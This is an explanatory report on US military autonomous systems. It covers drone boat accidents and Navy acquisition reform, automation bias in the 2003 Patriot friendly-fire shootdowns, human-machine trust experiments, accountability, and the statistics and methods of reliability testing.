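In July, a drone boat stalled off California. While officials tried to fix a software fault, another drone boat hit its starboard side, flew over its deck and landed in the water. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes a grey boat adrift and a black one approaching at high speed. Rival companies Saronic and BlackSea had built the boats. In an earlier test, a support boat was towing a BlackSea vessel when the vessel suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. Rescuers pulled out the captain, who declined medical attention.

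Reuters' only source for the causes was an anonymous person with direct knowledge of the matter, who blamed both accidents on a combination of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. This account doesn't establish how much the software failures and human error each contributed. The Navy and both builders declined to comment. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied control software for some of the vessels, but gave no public reason. L3Harris defended the safety of its product.

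The collision shows that a fault in one boat can endanger every boat around it. At 30 knots a boat covers about 150 metres in 10 seconds, so people who are busy with a stalled boat are unlikely to stop another one in time. A boat that stalls should automatically warn the others, which should keep clear without waiting for an order. If the warning fails, a moving boat's own sensors should still detect an obstacle ahead.

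In the towing accident, the support boat's captain presumably treated the drone boat as an inert load, but something in its controls could still open the throttle. Before anyone attaches a towline, the crew needs a physical switch that disconnects the engine from all software, and a light that shows the switch has worked.

Dividing the software between companies, as the Air Force does with its drone wingmen, also creates a risk that an order will be lost between one company's software and another's. An operator might press "stop" and see the autonomy software accept the order, although the engine controller never received it. The screen should show both the latest order and what the engine is doing.

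Nobody was seriously hurt, and finding such faults is one purpose of testing. The Navy was also attempting something difficult. According to Reuters, Ukraine's drone boats cost about $250,000 each and are mostly remote-controlled, while the United States wants swarms that move without human command and may pay a few million dollars per boat. Each Ukrainian boat needs its own driver, as Ukraine's ground robots do, but the driver doesn't have to hand over control at sea.

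### Drone boats in combat

A year later, in July 2026, the Navy confirmed the first live-fire exercise with BlackSea's boat, the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), according to Barrett (2026) in *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise*. The same month, three of Saronic's Corsairs hit a maintenance facility for ships and submarines in Iran in the first US combat strike by sea drones, as Barrett (2026) reports in *Sea drones strike Iranian port in combat first for US*.

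Human oversight is easy when the target is a building, because a person can choose and check it days in advance, and it will still be there if the radio fails on the way. The strike is therefore good evidence that the boats can reach a defended coast, but weak evidence that an operator could use them safely against one ship in a busy harbour.

That summer a Corsair also rescued a helicopter's pilot and gunner from the Strait of Hormuz, according to Vincent. Software can bring a boat quickly to a map position, but the boat must then approach people in the water without hitting them. The last few metres are a natural point for an operator to take over, provided the video is clear and arrives without much delay.

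In October the aircraft carrier Theodore Roosevelt and its escorts became the first carrier group to deploy with a medium-sized uncrewed vessel. Navy spokespeople did not say which model it was. The deployment could be a good test of supervising a vessel for weeks, although engineers on nearby ships make it easier than a solitary voyage. The most useful results would be how often operators had to take over and how often somebody had to go aboard.

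### The cost of fixing requirements early

The Navy's largest robotic projects at sea, the Large Unmanned Surface Vessel (LUSV) and the Extra Large Unmanned Undersea Vehicle (XLUUV), began much less flexibly. According to GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026), the Navy fully defined the requirements for both early on and then held them fixed. The LUSV, about the size of a large patrol craft, was to carry extra missiles or sensors for crewed ships. The XLUUV, Boeing's Orca, is a robotic submarine.

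Officials usually fix the design of a large warship before sea trials. Designers of crewed warships know roughly what a crew can do, but designers of an uncrewed vessel have to guess how well software will replace the crew. Suppose officials fix the number of cameras in the first year, and sea trials four years later show that operators keep missing small boats behind the vessel. Adding a camera now means changing the contract and reworking every hull under construction. The Navy may instead tell operators to turn the vessel every few minutes to look behind it.

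GAO links both programmes' difficulties to long schedules, less relevant capabilities and designs that could not adapt. The public version of its report gives no figures for the delays or extra costs, so readers cannot tell how much of the trouble came from fixed requirements and how much from immature technology.

The LUSV never reached production. In 2025 the Navy merged it with a medium-sized vessel to form the Modular Attack Surface Craft programme, which it had cancelled by April 2026. The Orca's status is less clear. A draft Navy memo proposed cancelling the Orca and the GARC for underperformance, according to Defense Daily's *Navy Looks To Cancel Orca XLUUV And GARC USV Programs*. The GARC was still in use the following July. In April Gassler told senators that the Navy was working on more prototypes and tests of large undersea vehicles.

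### The auditors' case for short cycles

GAO's review, published on 15 June 2026, is the public version of a classified report from March 2025. The auditors interviewed more than 200 Navy and Pentagon officials, studied plans and budgets, and visited the squadrons and naval centres that test the vessels. The review is strong evidence about how the Navy manages its programmes, but it is less useful for judging the vessels themselves because it leaves out the classified details.

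The auditors found that senior leaders had recognised for over a decade that the Navy needed to reorganise, but kept leaving their posts before they could do it. The Navy also ran its robots through separate offices for aircraft, surface ships and submarines. Each robot competed for money with the crewed ships or aircraft in its own office and usually lost. Technology that every kind of robot needs, such as sensors, had no obvious sponsor. The software operators use to control the robots has the same problem, because three offices can easily pay for three different interfaces.

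GAO recommended developing robots in short cycles, as leading companies do. A company builds a version, users try it, and the company changes the next version in response. In the camera example, operators would find the blind spot on the first few vessels, and the builder could fix it before making the rest.

Unsettled requirements contributed to the failure of the US Army's ground robots, which seems to be a reason to settle requirements early. But the Navy can settle only the basic need, such as carrying a certain load a certain distance, and leave the screens, alarms and software open. Short cycles also put several versions in service at once, so sailors have to learn the differences between them and mechanics need more kinds of spare parts.

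Uncrewed vessel programmes need a way to tell whether each new version is better than the last. GAO's *Uncrewed Maritime Systems* (2022) found that the Navy had no criteria for evaluating its prototypes.

### The Navy's response

The Navy agreed orally with GAO's three recommendations in March 2025. That December it set up a single office for robotic and autonomous systems, intended to consolidate 47 programmes, according to Military Times' *US Navy must improve process for developing autonomous systems, watchdog says*. The Maritime Executive reports about 200 projects from 25 offices, perhaps because it includes smaller efforts. When GAO published its review, it still listed all three recommendations as open until it could confirm what the Navy had done.

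The office replaced the Modular Attack Surface Craft with what it calls a marketplace. Companies demonstrate vessels they have largely developed themselves at sea, and those that succeed can get production contracts without further competition. Gassler told senators that this would get vessels to the fleet at least a year sooner, and that "the constraint is no longer engineering". That was optimistic nine months after the collision off California, although the Navy had tested larger prototypes for years.

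In September the Navy announced contracts with three companies for 30 medium uncrewed vessels at around $40 million each (Ceder, 2026, *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs*). In April Gassler had estimated a total of about $6.2 billion for some 70 vessels, including five years of running costs. That is almost $90 million per vessel, which suggests that more than half the money will be spent on things other than construction.

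The marketplace follows only part of GAO's advice. Regular new rounds let companies offer improved versions, and a five-year life means the Navy will not be stuck with a bad design for decades. But if a company designs a vessel at its own expense, sailors may not try the controls until the design is nearly finished. The Navy should therefore have ordinary sailors supervise the vessels during the demonstrations and introduce some faults without warning them.

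The vessels will carry weapons, sensors or supplies in standard shipping containers. Trinque said that the Navy had learned from its littoral combat ship, which combined new hulls, new equipment and a new way of swapping it, and "collapsed under its own weight". Using containers of proven equipment is simpler, but swapping them can quickly change the operator's job. If the crew in port replaces a radar with missiles, the vessel comes under the Directive, and the operator may need different training and a different screen.

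The new office has not yet solved the problem of turnover. In April Gassler expected the head of the office to serve four to six years. The Navy removed Gassler in August, after eight months, according to Navy Times' *Navy removes the head of its drone program* (2026). Christopher Miller took over as acting head, reporting directly to the official performing the under secretary's duties. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Shakes Up its Unmanned-Systems Office Once Again* notes that companies had already complained about repeated changes in how the Navy buys these vessels. Between 2015 and 2018 the Navy had two offices covering all kinds of robots, and it closed both within a few years. If operators report a confusing alarm on the first of the 30 vessels, the new office will need to last long enough to fix it on the others.

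## Why do operators miss the machine's mistakes?

Robot programmes on land, in the air and at sea all rely on a person to notice the machine's mistakes. The main criticism of this arrangement is that people are bad at noticing them. Someone who mostly watches a machine that is nearly always right becomes bad at catching its rare mistakes, and may become worse as the machine improves.

The best-documented case is the Patriot, an American missile system that defends troops and bases against aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its computer can classify a target and fire at it while a crew supervises. So although a Patriot does not drive itself, its crews have had much the same job as a robot's supervisor since the 1980s.

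### Bias, complacency and lost skill

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. If the armed scout's software labels a farmer with a spade as a "fighter" and the operator approves the shot, psychologists call that an error of commission. If the software doesn't label a real fighter and the operator overlooks him, that is an error of omission. Both happen because reading a label takes less effort than studying a picture, and the label is usually right.

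Operators grow complacent over time. After weeks in which every check has confirmed the software's answer, another seems hardly worth the trouble. Even operators who keep trying will struggle, because watching for something that almost never happens is mentally demanding. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls an American general asking how to keep a Patriot crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years.

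Situational awareness is knowing what is around you, what it means and what is likely to happen next. A driver builds this knowledge by driving. If software drives, the operator may look up when an alarm sounds and not know which street the scout is in or where the platoon has gone.

Operators lose skills over months or years. An operator who rarely has to identify a target without a label gets worse at it, just as airline pilots can get worse at flying by hand when they rely too much on the autopilot.

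These problems need different remedies. Shorter shifts help a tired operator pay attention, but they don't help one who has forgotten how to tell a rifle from a spade.

### The Tornado

The Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which a person must approve each shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless a person stops it. According to Hawley, engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there are no friendly aircraft. When the Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army advised against using the automatic mode. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage every step of an interception.

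In the early hours of 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile crew shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, reports that the crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the Tornado began its descent. A symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. The crew fired after their equipment sent an electronic challenge, which friendly aircraft answer automatically with a code, and got no reply.

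According to the British inquiry, the crew had about one minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. The inquiry's figure is probably more reliable, because the inquiry had witness statements from both countries and the aircraft's data recorder. But even a minute is short for people who think a missile is about to hit them.

The computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile from its flight path and its failure to answer the challenge. The criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a descending Tornado met them. Investigators thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

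The Tornado did not answer because its transponder had a fault, probably a power failure, which the cockpit may not have shown. The battery could have checked for a simpler, unencrypted code common to all coalition aircraft, but nobody had loaded it. That check would also have failed if the whole transponder had lost power, but the inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor.

The silence helped cause the computer to misclassify the aircraft as a missile, and then seemed to the crew to confirm that classification. A human check adds little if it relies on the same evidence as the software. Headquarters might have provided separate evidence, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

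Waiting might also have prevented the mistake, because the inquiry found that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had taught its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

### The F/A-18

Commanders responded by asking for a second check before each shot. They left the system in automatic mode but had the batteries put their launchers on standby, so no missile could launch until someone readied a launcher.

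On 2 April, according to Hawley, radar interference produced a false track that the computer classified as a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only that the crews prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker found no ballistic missile but did find a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. UPI (2003) reported that in his last email home, White had listed avoiding Patriot missiles among the main worries of flying over Iraq.

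The officer either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it in the rush. This was mainly a loss of situational awareness about the weapon itself, rather than about what was in the sky. The commanders had added a human decision, but the officer making it did not realise that readying the launcher would now make it fire. Designers could have prevented this particular mistake with a ready button that warned, in plain words, that the launcher would fire at once.

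### What the investigators concluded

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, found that the Patriot system's largely automatic operation, and its operators' training to trust the software, suited a heavy missile attack better than a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success overall. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or deaths. But it recommended giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training.

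The board put at least as much emphasis on the identification equipment, which had performed badly in many earlier exercises, and on poor communication between air defence systems. Overtrust was therefore only part of the cause. The British inquiry concluded that a working transponder would have saved the Tornado no matter how much its attackers trusted their computer.

Hawley investigated the two incidents for the Army and traced them to decisions made years before. Operational tests had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified aircraft. Engineers did not fully fix the problem, and the training courses never covered it. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key crew positions and taught them routines rather than judgement. The Army's own board of inquiry called the Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

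Hawley had warned the Army about these dangers in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he may be inclined to see his prediction confirmed. But the Defense Science Board and the British inquiry reached similar conclusions about training and trust.

### Why rare mistakes are harder to catch

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 10 are wrong. An operator who catches 90% of the mistakes approves one wrong target, and an operator who catches 50% approves five. An operator who approves everything without looking is still right 99% of the time, so commanders may not notice the lack of checking until somebody investigates a strike.

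If the operator checks 20 targets a shift, about four shifts in five contain no mistakes, so the operator gets little practice at spotting them and little reward for looking.

Careful operators can also seem like a nuisance. Suppose the machine selects 1,000 targets, ten of them by mistake. An operator catches nine of the mistakes but wrongly rejects 5% of the 990 good targets, or about 50. Only nine of the operator's 59 or so objections are then justified. A commander who sees enemy fighters escape because of the other 50 may well tell the operator to object less.

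Better software usually still helps, but some of the benefit can disappear if the operator relaxes:

| Wrong targets per 1,000 | Share the operator catches | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 1 |
| 10 | 50% | 5 |
| 2 | 90% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 40% | 1.2 |

Software that makes two mistakes instead of ten should cut wrong approvals by four fifths if the operator still catches the same share of mistakes. But if the operator's catch rate falls to 40%, slightly more mistakes get through than before.

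There is good evidence that operators relax when a machine is consistently accurate. A 2016 review, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied.

Even a low error rate can make a large share of alarms false when real threats are rare. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 2003 war, while the Patriots had to stop only nine ballistic missiles. If the computer had mistaken just one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so almost a third of its alarms would have been false. Two of the 11 actual engagements by American crews, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft.

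### Experiments with aircraft pictures

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. The participants learned to look at the shape of the wings and tail, practised on five pictures and then judged ten more. They had seven or ten seconds for each, and part of the aircraft was hidden. After most answers, they got advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answers. The advice was right or wrong at random.

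People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those who knew somewhat more and 16% for those who knew the most. A short introductory course could therefore make operators trust AI more before further training makes them more discerning, although the researchers compared different people and did not follow anyone through a course. People who had got every practice picture right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who had got them all wrong.

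Changing an answer is sensible if the advice is right, so these figures do not measure mistakes directly. The average participant got 53% of the practice pictures right, when guessing would have given about 50%. People who can't do a task have little reason to stick to their own answer, so the results are a weak guide to how trained crews would behave.

Kahn and colleagues ran the same test with 236 US Army cadets at West Point. They compared them with 702 of the earlier participants, civilians aged 25 or younger who had been to university. When the AI gave wrong advice about one of the easier pictures, the cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the civilians about 18%, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI.

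That is encouraging, but military education may not be the reason. West Point selects its students, the civilians had taken the test three years earlier, and the cadets were much better at the task from the start, getting 77% of practice pictures right against the civilians' 52%. The adjustment may not have fully accounted for these differences. Following wrong advice one time in 12 would still be far too often if each picture were a real aircraft.

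Real supervision is probably harder than this test. The participants had to give their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas an operator usually sees the software's label first. Wrong advice was also common, which gave people a reason to stay alert, and the cadets typically finished in 12 minutes. A crew that has seen no mistake for three weeks might do much worse. The test could not measure errors of omission, because nobody had a chance to notice something the AI had failed to mention.

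### People make mistakes without help

Defenders of automation reply that people also shoot at the wrong targets, as Ramos's platoon did in Afghanistan without any AI.

Operators can also be wrong to overrule a machine. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its answer. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. In the aircraft experiment, whatever protected cadets from wrong advice did not make them better than civilians at accepting correct advice. Some cadets may have rejected correct advice because they were confident in their first answer, not because they distrusted the machine, but the test could not separate the two.

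Friendly fire is still common enough to worry about. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that another American aircraft shot down an F-16 on 4 December, and that Kuwaiti air defences had shot down three American F-15Es in March. The Pentagon has not said what part automation played on 4 December, so that loss is not yet evidence for either side of the argument about automation.

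Critics should compare a supervised machine with the people who would otherwise do the job, not with a perfect operator. In 2003, crews working by hand might have spared both aircraft but let a ballistic missile through. Hawley accepts this and supports a high level of automation against large missile attacks, which could overwhelm people who tried to control every shot.

But the comparison does not justify a badly designed system of human and computer. The Patriot crews had a fast computer and human judgement available, but still shot down aircraft that a call to the right headquarters might have saved.

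### How well do the remedies work?

Training is the most popular remedy, and the evidence for it is mixed. After 2003 the Army added incidents like the two shootdowns to its Patriot courses and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. It did not make the courses much longer, and it kept moving people to other jobs before they became expert. In the Army's 2006 tests of new Patriot software, crews still shot down friendly aircraft all too often, according to Hawley. Those crews had not reached their training goals beforehand, so the result is better evidence about poor training than about the limits of good training.

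Hawley recommends practising on difficult and confusing cases instead of repeating drills. This should help with lost skill and automation bias, because operators learn what the computer's mistakes look like. It will help less with boredom. It is also hard to simulate extreme situations, where a skilled person is most needed.

Another approach is to tell operators how reliable the software is. In Kahn and colleagues' experiment, cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and 4.6% when told testing was unfinished. The researchers see this as a sign of well-judged trust. But both advisers were wrong equally often, so the cadets' extra trust in the "tested" one was unwarranted. They could not have known that, and in real life they would be right to care about testing. If operators respond to such labels, the labels need to be true and to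 cover the conditions in which the operators are fighting.

Better screens can help, but extra information does not always do so. According to a 2025 review cited by Kahn and colleagues, the most effective designs make people check the evidence themselves, while simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. Similarly, in the earlier experiments with uncrewed vehicles, fuller explanations did not help students reject wrong advice. Experienced operators need good design too. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that confusing interfaces contribute to automation bias even in highly trained pilots.

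For example, the scout's screen could show the man in the street without a label, and the operator would enter what the man is holding before seeing the software's answer. If the two answers differed, the system would block the shot until the operator had looked again. This would make the human check more independent, but it would take several seconds. An operator with five seconds to spare might manage it once, but one supervising four scouts might not.

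Test errors are a promising way to keep people alert. Airport security staff already see occasional fake images of weapons on their X-ray screens. Suppose 1,000 targets contain ten genuine mistakes, and a programme adds 40 deliberately wrong targets. The operator then meets a mistake about once in 21 targets instead of once in 100. The programme can also use the test errors to estimate the share of mistakes the operator catches. If the operator catches 30 of the 40, that share is about 75%, give or take 13 percentage points.

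People make fewer errors with aids of varying accuracy, which gives this idea some indirect support. However, operators may learn to recognise the fakes without getting better at spotting real mistakes. Engineers would also have to make sure that approving a fake target could never launch a real weapon, which is a good reason to start in training and on unarmed patrols.

Adding more people does not reliably catch the machine's mistakes. The second check introduced after the Tornado was shot down did not prevent the loss of the F/A-18. The Air Force then barred Patriots from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval. Patriots were involved in no more friendly-fire incidents in that war, but there were also no more ballistic missiles for them to stop. Hawley thinks approval would often have come too late to stop one. The Army later tried a larger command post with a fuller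 picture of the sky. This is a better idea because the extra people would also have had extra information.

None of these remedies makes a bored person a dependable last safeguard, and Hawley thinks it unreasonable to expect anyone to supervise a complex automated system reliably. That may be too pessimistic for a scout vehicle whose operator can stop it and think, but it seems about right for a weapon whose operator has ten seconds to decide after a month of quiet. Designers of such a weapon should reduce the number of mistakes that only the operator can catch, for instance by narrowing the target criteria or prohibiting firing where friendly aircraft are known to fly.

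### Who takes the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has argued that operators can become a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Similarly, the person nearest to an automated system may take the blame for its failure, even if they had little real control, and so protect the system and its designers.

The Patriot cases partly fit this description. An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the officer who ordered the launchers to ready in the F/A-18 incident, because it found there was enough evidence to stop the missile after launch. Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted because the board had the benefit of hindsight. White's father, a former combat pilot, said of the soldiers, "I personally do not hold these young men responsible", in a press report that the AI Incident Database reproduces.

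The crew that shot down the Tornado fared better. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within its procedures. The British inquiry also identified a wide range of causes, from the computer's criteria to the planning of air routes. It described the operators as fully trained, while FlightGlobal called them newly trained. Both may be true, since operators can complete all the required training even if that training is inadequate.

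Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) examines four cases, including the Vincennes and the 2003 Patriot incidents, and argues that choices by senior procurement officials and contractors were central to how software contributed to the risk. Ding does not deny that operators made errors, but the argument makes the Vincennes a less clear example of people spoiling the work of a good machine.

The same question will arise with robots. In a letter headed *Controlling armed robots*, Hawley warns their future users about the "illusion of control". Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses made a similar point about AI targeting software in September 2026, telling Congress that human approval may not be enough.

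Operators are sometimes at fault. An operator who has time to look at the screen but approves a strike without looking has failed at the job. American rules also require operators to use appropriate care, and that duty would mean little if every error counted as a design flaw.

Investigators could use a simulator to separate mistakes caused by the design or training from mistakes particular to one crew. They would give ten other trained crews the same screen, information and number of seconds to decide. If eight of the ten fire, punishing the original crew will not prevent the next accident, and the programme office should change the design or the training. If only one fires, the investigators have better reason to look at what the original crew did wrong.

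The answer also affects what the programme can learn, because operators would have to supply much of the material for the Senate committee's proposed repository of failures. An operator who nearly approved a shot at a farmer is best placed to explain how the label misled them, but is unlikely to volunteer this if the last operator who reported a mistake got a reprimand.

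## How is reliability tested, and can testing keep up with faster buying?

Before an army relies on a robot in combat, it should know how often the machine makes mistakes and how many of them its operators catch. Critics say armies often buy robots without finding out. Testing is hard partly because it takes a very large number of trials to show that a serious failure is rare. The United States has also cut its independent test office while trying to buy drones faster.

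### What testers need to show

The armed scout must drive where the operator sends it, keep its radio link and point its gun where the operator aims. The operator must be able to control it, which includes noticing when it does something odd and stopping it in time. Together they must manage this even when rain blurs the picture, a jammer keeps cutting the link and the enemy has put a heated dummy in a window.

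Testing the machine and the operator separately can miss problems that arise when they work together. For example, the software might raise four times as many false alarms in rain as in sunshine. Engineers might accept that because it still finds every fighter, and operators might have done well in training with clear pictures. But in the rain, the operators may start to dismiss alarms without looking.

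The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of autonomous and AI-enabled systems, requires testers to evaluate people and machines together. They must measure how often the system does its task correctly, how often it does something unintended and how quickly it responds. They must also find out how well users can predict its actions, including when it operates outside the conditions its designers planned for. In other tests, they try to deceive the AI.

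The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) acknowledges that the Pentagon's measures of how people and autonomous machines work together are "not yet comprehensive or mature". The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), who runs the Pentagon's independent test office, notes that surveys are often the only way to evaluate operators' workload, fatigue and frustration. But such ratings can hide mistakes, as they did in the Army's simulated tanks, so testers should also count missed targets and wrong approvals.

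### How many trials are enough?

Reliability is the probability that a trial, such as one supply run, ends without a failure. If that probability is R, the chance of n successes in a row is Rⁿ. An unreliable robot might get through a short test by luck, so testers want that chance to be small. If they want confidence C, they need enough trials to bring it down to 1 − C:

Rⁿ = 1 − C, so n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

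To show 99% reliability with 90% confidence, testers need 230 trials with no failures (ln(0.10) / ln(0.99) = 229.1, rounded up).

| Reliability to show | Trials without failure, at 90% confidence | Time at ten trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22 | 3 days |
| 95% | 45 | 5 days |
| 99% | 230 | 23 days |
| 99.9% | 2,302 | 231 days |

The 90% confidence means that a robot with less than 99% reliability has at most a 10% chance of passing. A good robot can also fail the test, since one that fails on average only once in 1,000 trials still has a 21% chance of at least one failure in 230. Testers can allow for one failure, but then they need 388 trials. They have to decide this in advance, because if they start again after every failure, even a poor robot will eventually pass by chance.

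Testing how well operators catch the software's mistakes is harder still. To show with 90% confidence that they catch at least 90% of mistakes, operators must catch 22 out of 22. If the software is wrong about one target in 100, the test needs about 2,200 targets. Testers can save time by adding mistakes deliberately, but operators who see a mistake every few minutes will probably stay more alert than they would in a quiet month on duty, so the test would overstate how many they catch in service.

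### When the formula misleads

The formula works only if the trials are independent, the test conditions represent those in combat and the software stays the same, and all three assumptions are hard to meet with robots.

Runs on the same day share the same weather, ground and crew. If the robot's failures depend almost entirely on the weather, 23 runs on each of ten days amount to only ten independent trials. Ten successes in ten trials show only that reliability is at least 79%, with 90% confidence.

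Even a simple list of test conditions soon becomes unmanageable. Four kinds of weather, three levels of jamming, three types of terrain, three enemy tricks, and day or night make 216 combinations. Testing each one 230 times would take 49,680 trials. The Department of Defense's guidebook estimates that a real autonomous system could easily face billions or trillions of combinations.

Testers can reduce the number of combinations with combinatorial testing, which systematically covers interactions between conditions. In this example, 12 well-chosen combinations include every possible pair, such as fog with heavy jamming. This works well for finding faults that two conditions cause together, but it can miss a fault that occurs only when fog, jamming and darkness are all present. Twelve trials are also far too few to show how often the robot will fail.

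An enemy makes it even harder to choose representative test conditions. Suppose the scout mistakes a man under a wet blanket for a rock, but testers try this in only one trial in 1,000. The robot could look 99.9% reliable in testing, then fail far more often once the enemy discovers the weakness and gives its fighters wet blankets. Realistic testing therefore needs people who play the enemy, look for weaknesses and exploit them repeatedly.

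Software that learns from examples is also hard to test, because engineers cannot fully predict how it will treat a new one. The Department of Defense's guidebook describes a vehicle that might learn to stop for a certain shade of red rather than for stop signs. It would pass every test in which the only red object was a stop sign. The operational testing manual requires testers to withhold an independent set of data from the developers, including examples unlike those the software has learned from. This should catch software that has only learned to pass familiar tests, provided the new examples are different enough.

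The Department of Defense's manual doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, or to generative AI. The department says it will extend the manual when test methods mature. This exclusion is awkward because software trained by reinforcement learning was already flying a modified F-16 in mock dogfights against a human pilot in 2023. The Directive's general testing rules still apply to weapons that use such software.

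Frequent updates can prevent testers from collecting enough trials. If a company releases a new version every two weeks and testers run ten trials a day, each version gets 140 trials. With no failures, that shows 98.4% reliability, but the count restarts with the next version. Testers can reuse some earlier results if engineers have kept the changed part separate from the rest. They can also repeat old trials automatically to check that nothing has become worse. If the software keeps learning in service, test results describe it only as it was when tested, according to the guidebook.

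People change how they use weapons, too. The guidebook gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb for fixed targets such as buildings, which aircrews learned to use against moving vehicles. Similarly, trials with boxes of ammunition provide little evidence of how a supply robot will perform if an operator later sends it to collect casualties.

### Can simulation fill the gap?

A computer can run thousands of simulated missions overnight, including ones too dangerous to stage. According to the DOT&E report, testers need simulation because they cannot stage every combat situation. But if the simulated camera works better in rain than the real one, more runs will only repeat the error.

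To validate a simulation, testers run some of the same missions with the real robot and compare the results. This takes money and staff. In fiscal 2025, the test office rejected one test plan and one overall test strategy because there were not enough resources for this work. Recent programmes for ships' electronic warfare equipment had only two validated models of enemy threats to test against. A robot programme that wants to simulate jamming may face a similar shortage of validated models.

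GAO's July 2026 assessment of weapon programmes suggests that few are well prepared to use simulation in this way. Only four of the 48 programmes that answered its questions on development methods had developed or planned a full digital twin, a virtual copy that updates automatically with data from the real machine. GAO reports that one of the four, the Navy's MQ-25 drone programme, receives data from its manufacturers only every three months but plans to automate this.

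Simulation is most useful for finding conditions in which a robot might fail, which testers can then try with the real machine. It is weaker evidence that the robot is safe in conditions nobody has tried.

### Runtime limits and staged release

Engineers can also limit the damage from faults they have not found. In runtime assurance, a simple program monitors a complicated one and takes over if it is about to break a rule. On the scout, the simple program might lock the gun whenever the vehicle leaves an agreed area. Testers can check such a program far more thoroughly than a learned target detector.

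There is good evidence that runtime monitoring works for some dangers. Since 2014, US Air Force F-16s have carried a system that predicts when the plane is about to hit the ground and pulls it up if the pilot doesn't react. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots. The system relies on a map of the ground, but no equivalent map shows which people in a village are fighters. A runtime limit can keep the gun inside its area, but it usually can't tell whether a man there is a farmer. The monitor also needs its own correct information. If a monitor had used the same wrong weight as the autopilot of the drone that crashed in April, it might have made the same mistake.

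In a staged release, an army gives a new version to a few units before the rest. Suppose an update causes a dangerous fault once in 1,000 missions. The chance of seeing the fault is only 10% if ten robots complete ten missions each, but 63% if 100 robots do. A short first stage therefore catches common faults but can easily miss rare ones. The manual requires testers to support ways to switch a fielded system back to an earlier version or a safer mode, which is valuable when a fault appears after the wider release.

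The best evidence for releasing in stages comes from the commercial companies whose short development cycles GAO has urged the Navy to copy. They start with a basic product that users can try. Only 16 of the 48 programmes had fully done this, had begun to or planned to. Although 45 said they used or planned to use user feedback, only 13 had or planned formal agreements to keep users involved during development. Without an agreement, a programme can more easily leave an operator's complaint about a screen until the next contract.

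Commercial practice is only a partial guide, because a company can usually recall a faulty product or send out a fix, while an army may not be able to reach a robot whose communications are jammed.

### What auditors found across programmes

GAO's July assessment covers 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive weapon programmes, which will cost more than $2.4 trillion to develop and buy. Most of the programmes are not for robots, so the findings are better evidence about how the Pentagon buys weapons than about autonomy.

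GAO found that in the previous year eight programmes had delayed steps such as operational testing or the decision on full production without moving the date the weapon was due to be ready. If testing starts six months late but the deadline stays the same, testers have less time to find faults and engineers have less time to fix them. GAO thinks more delays are likely.

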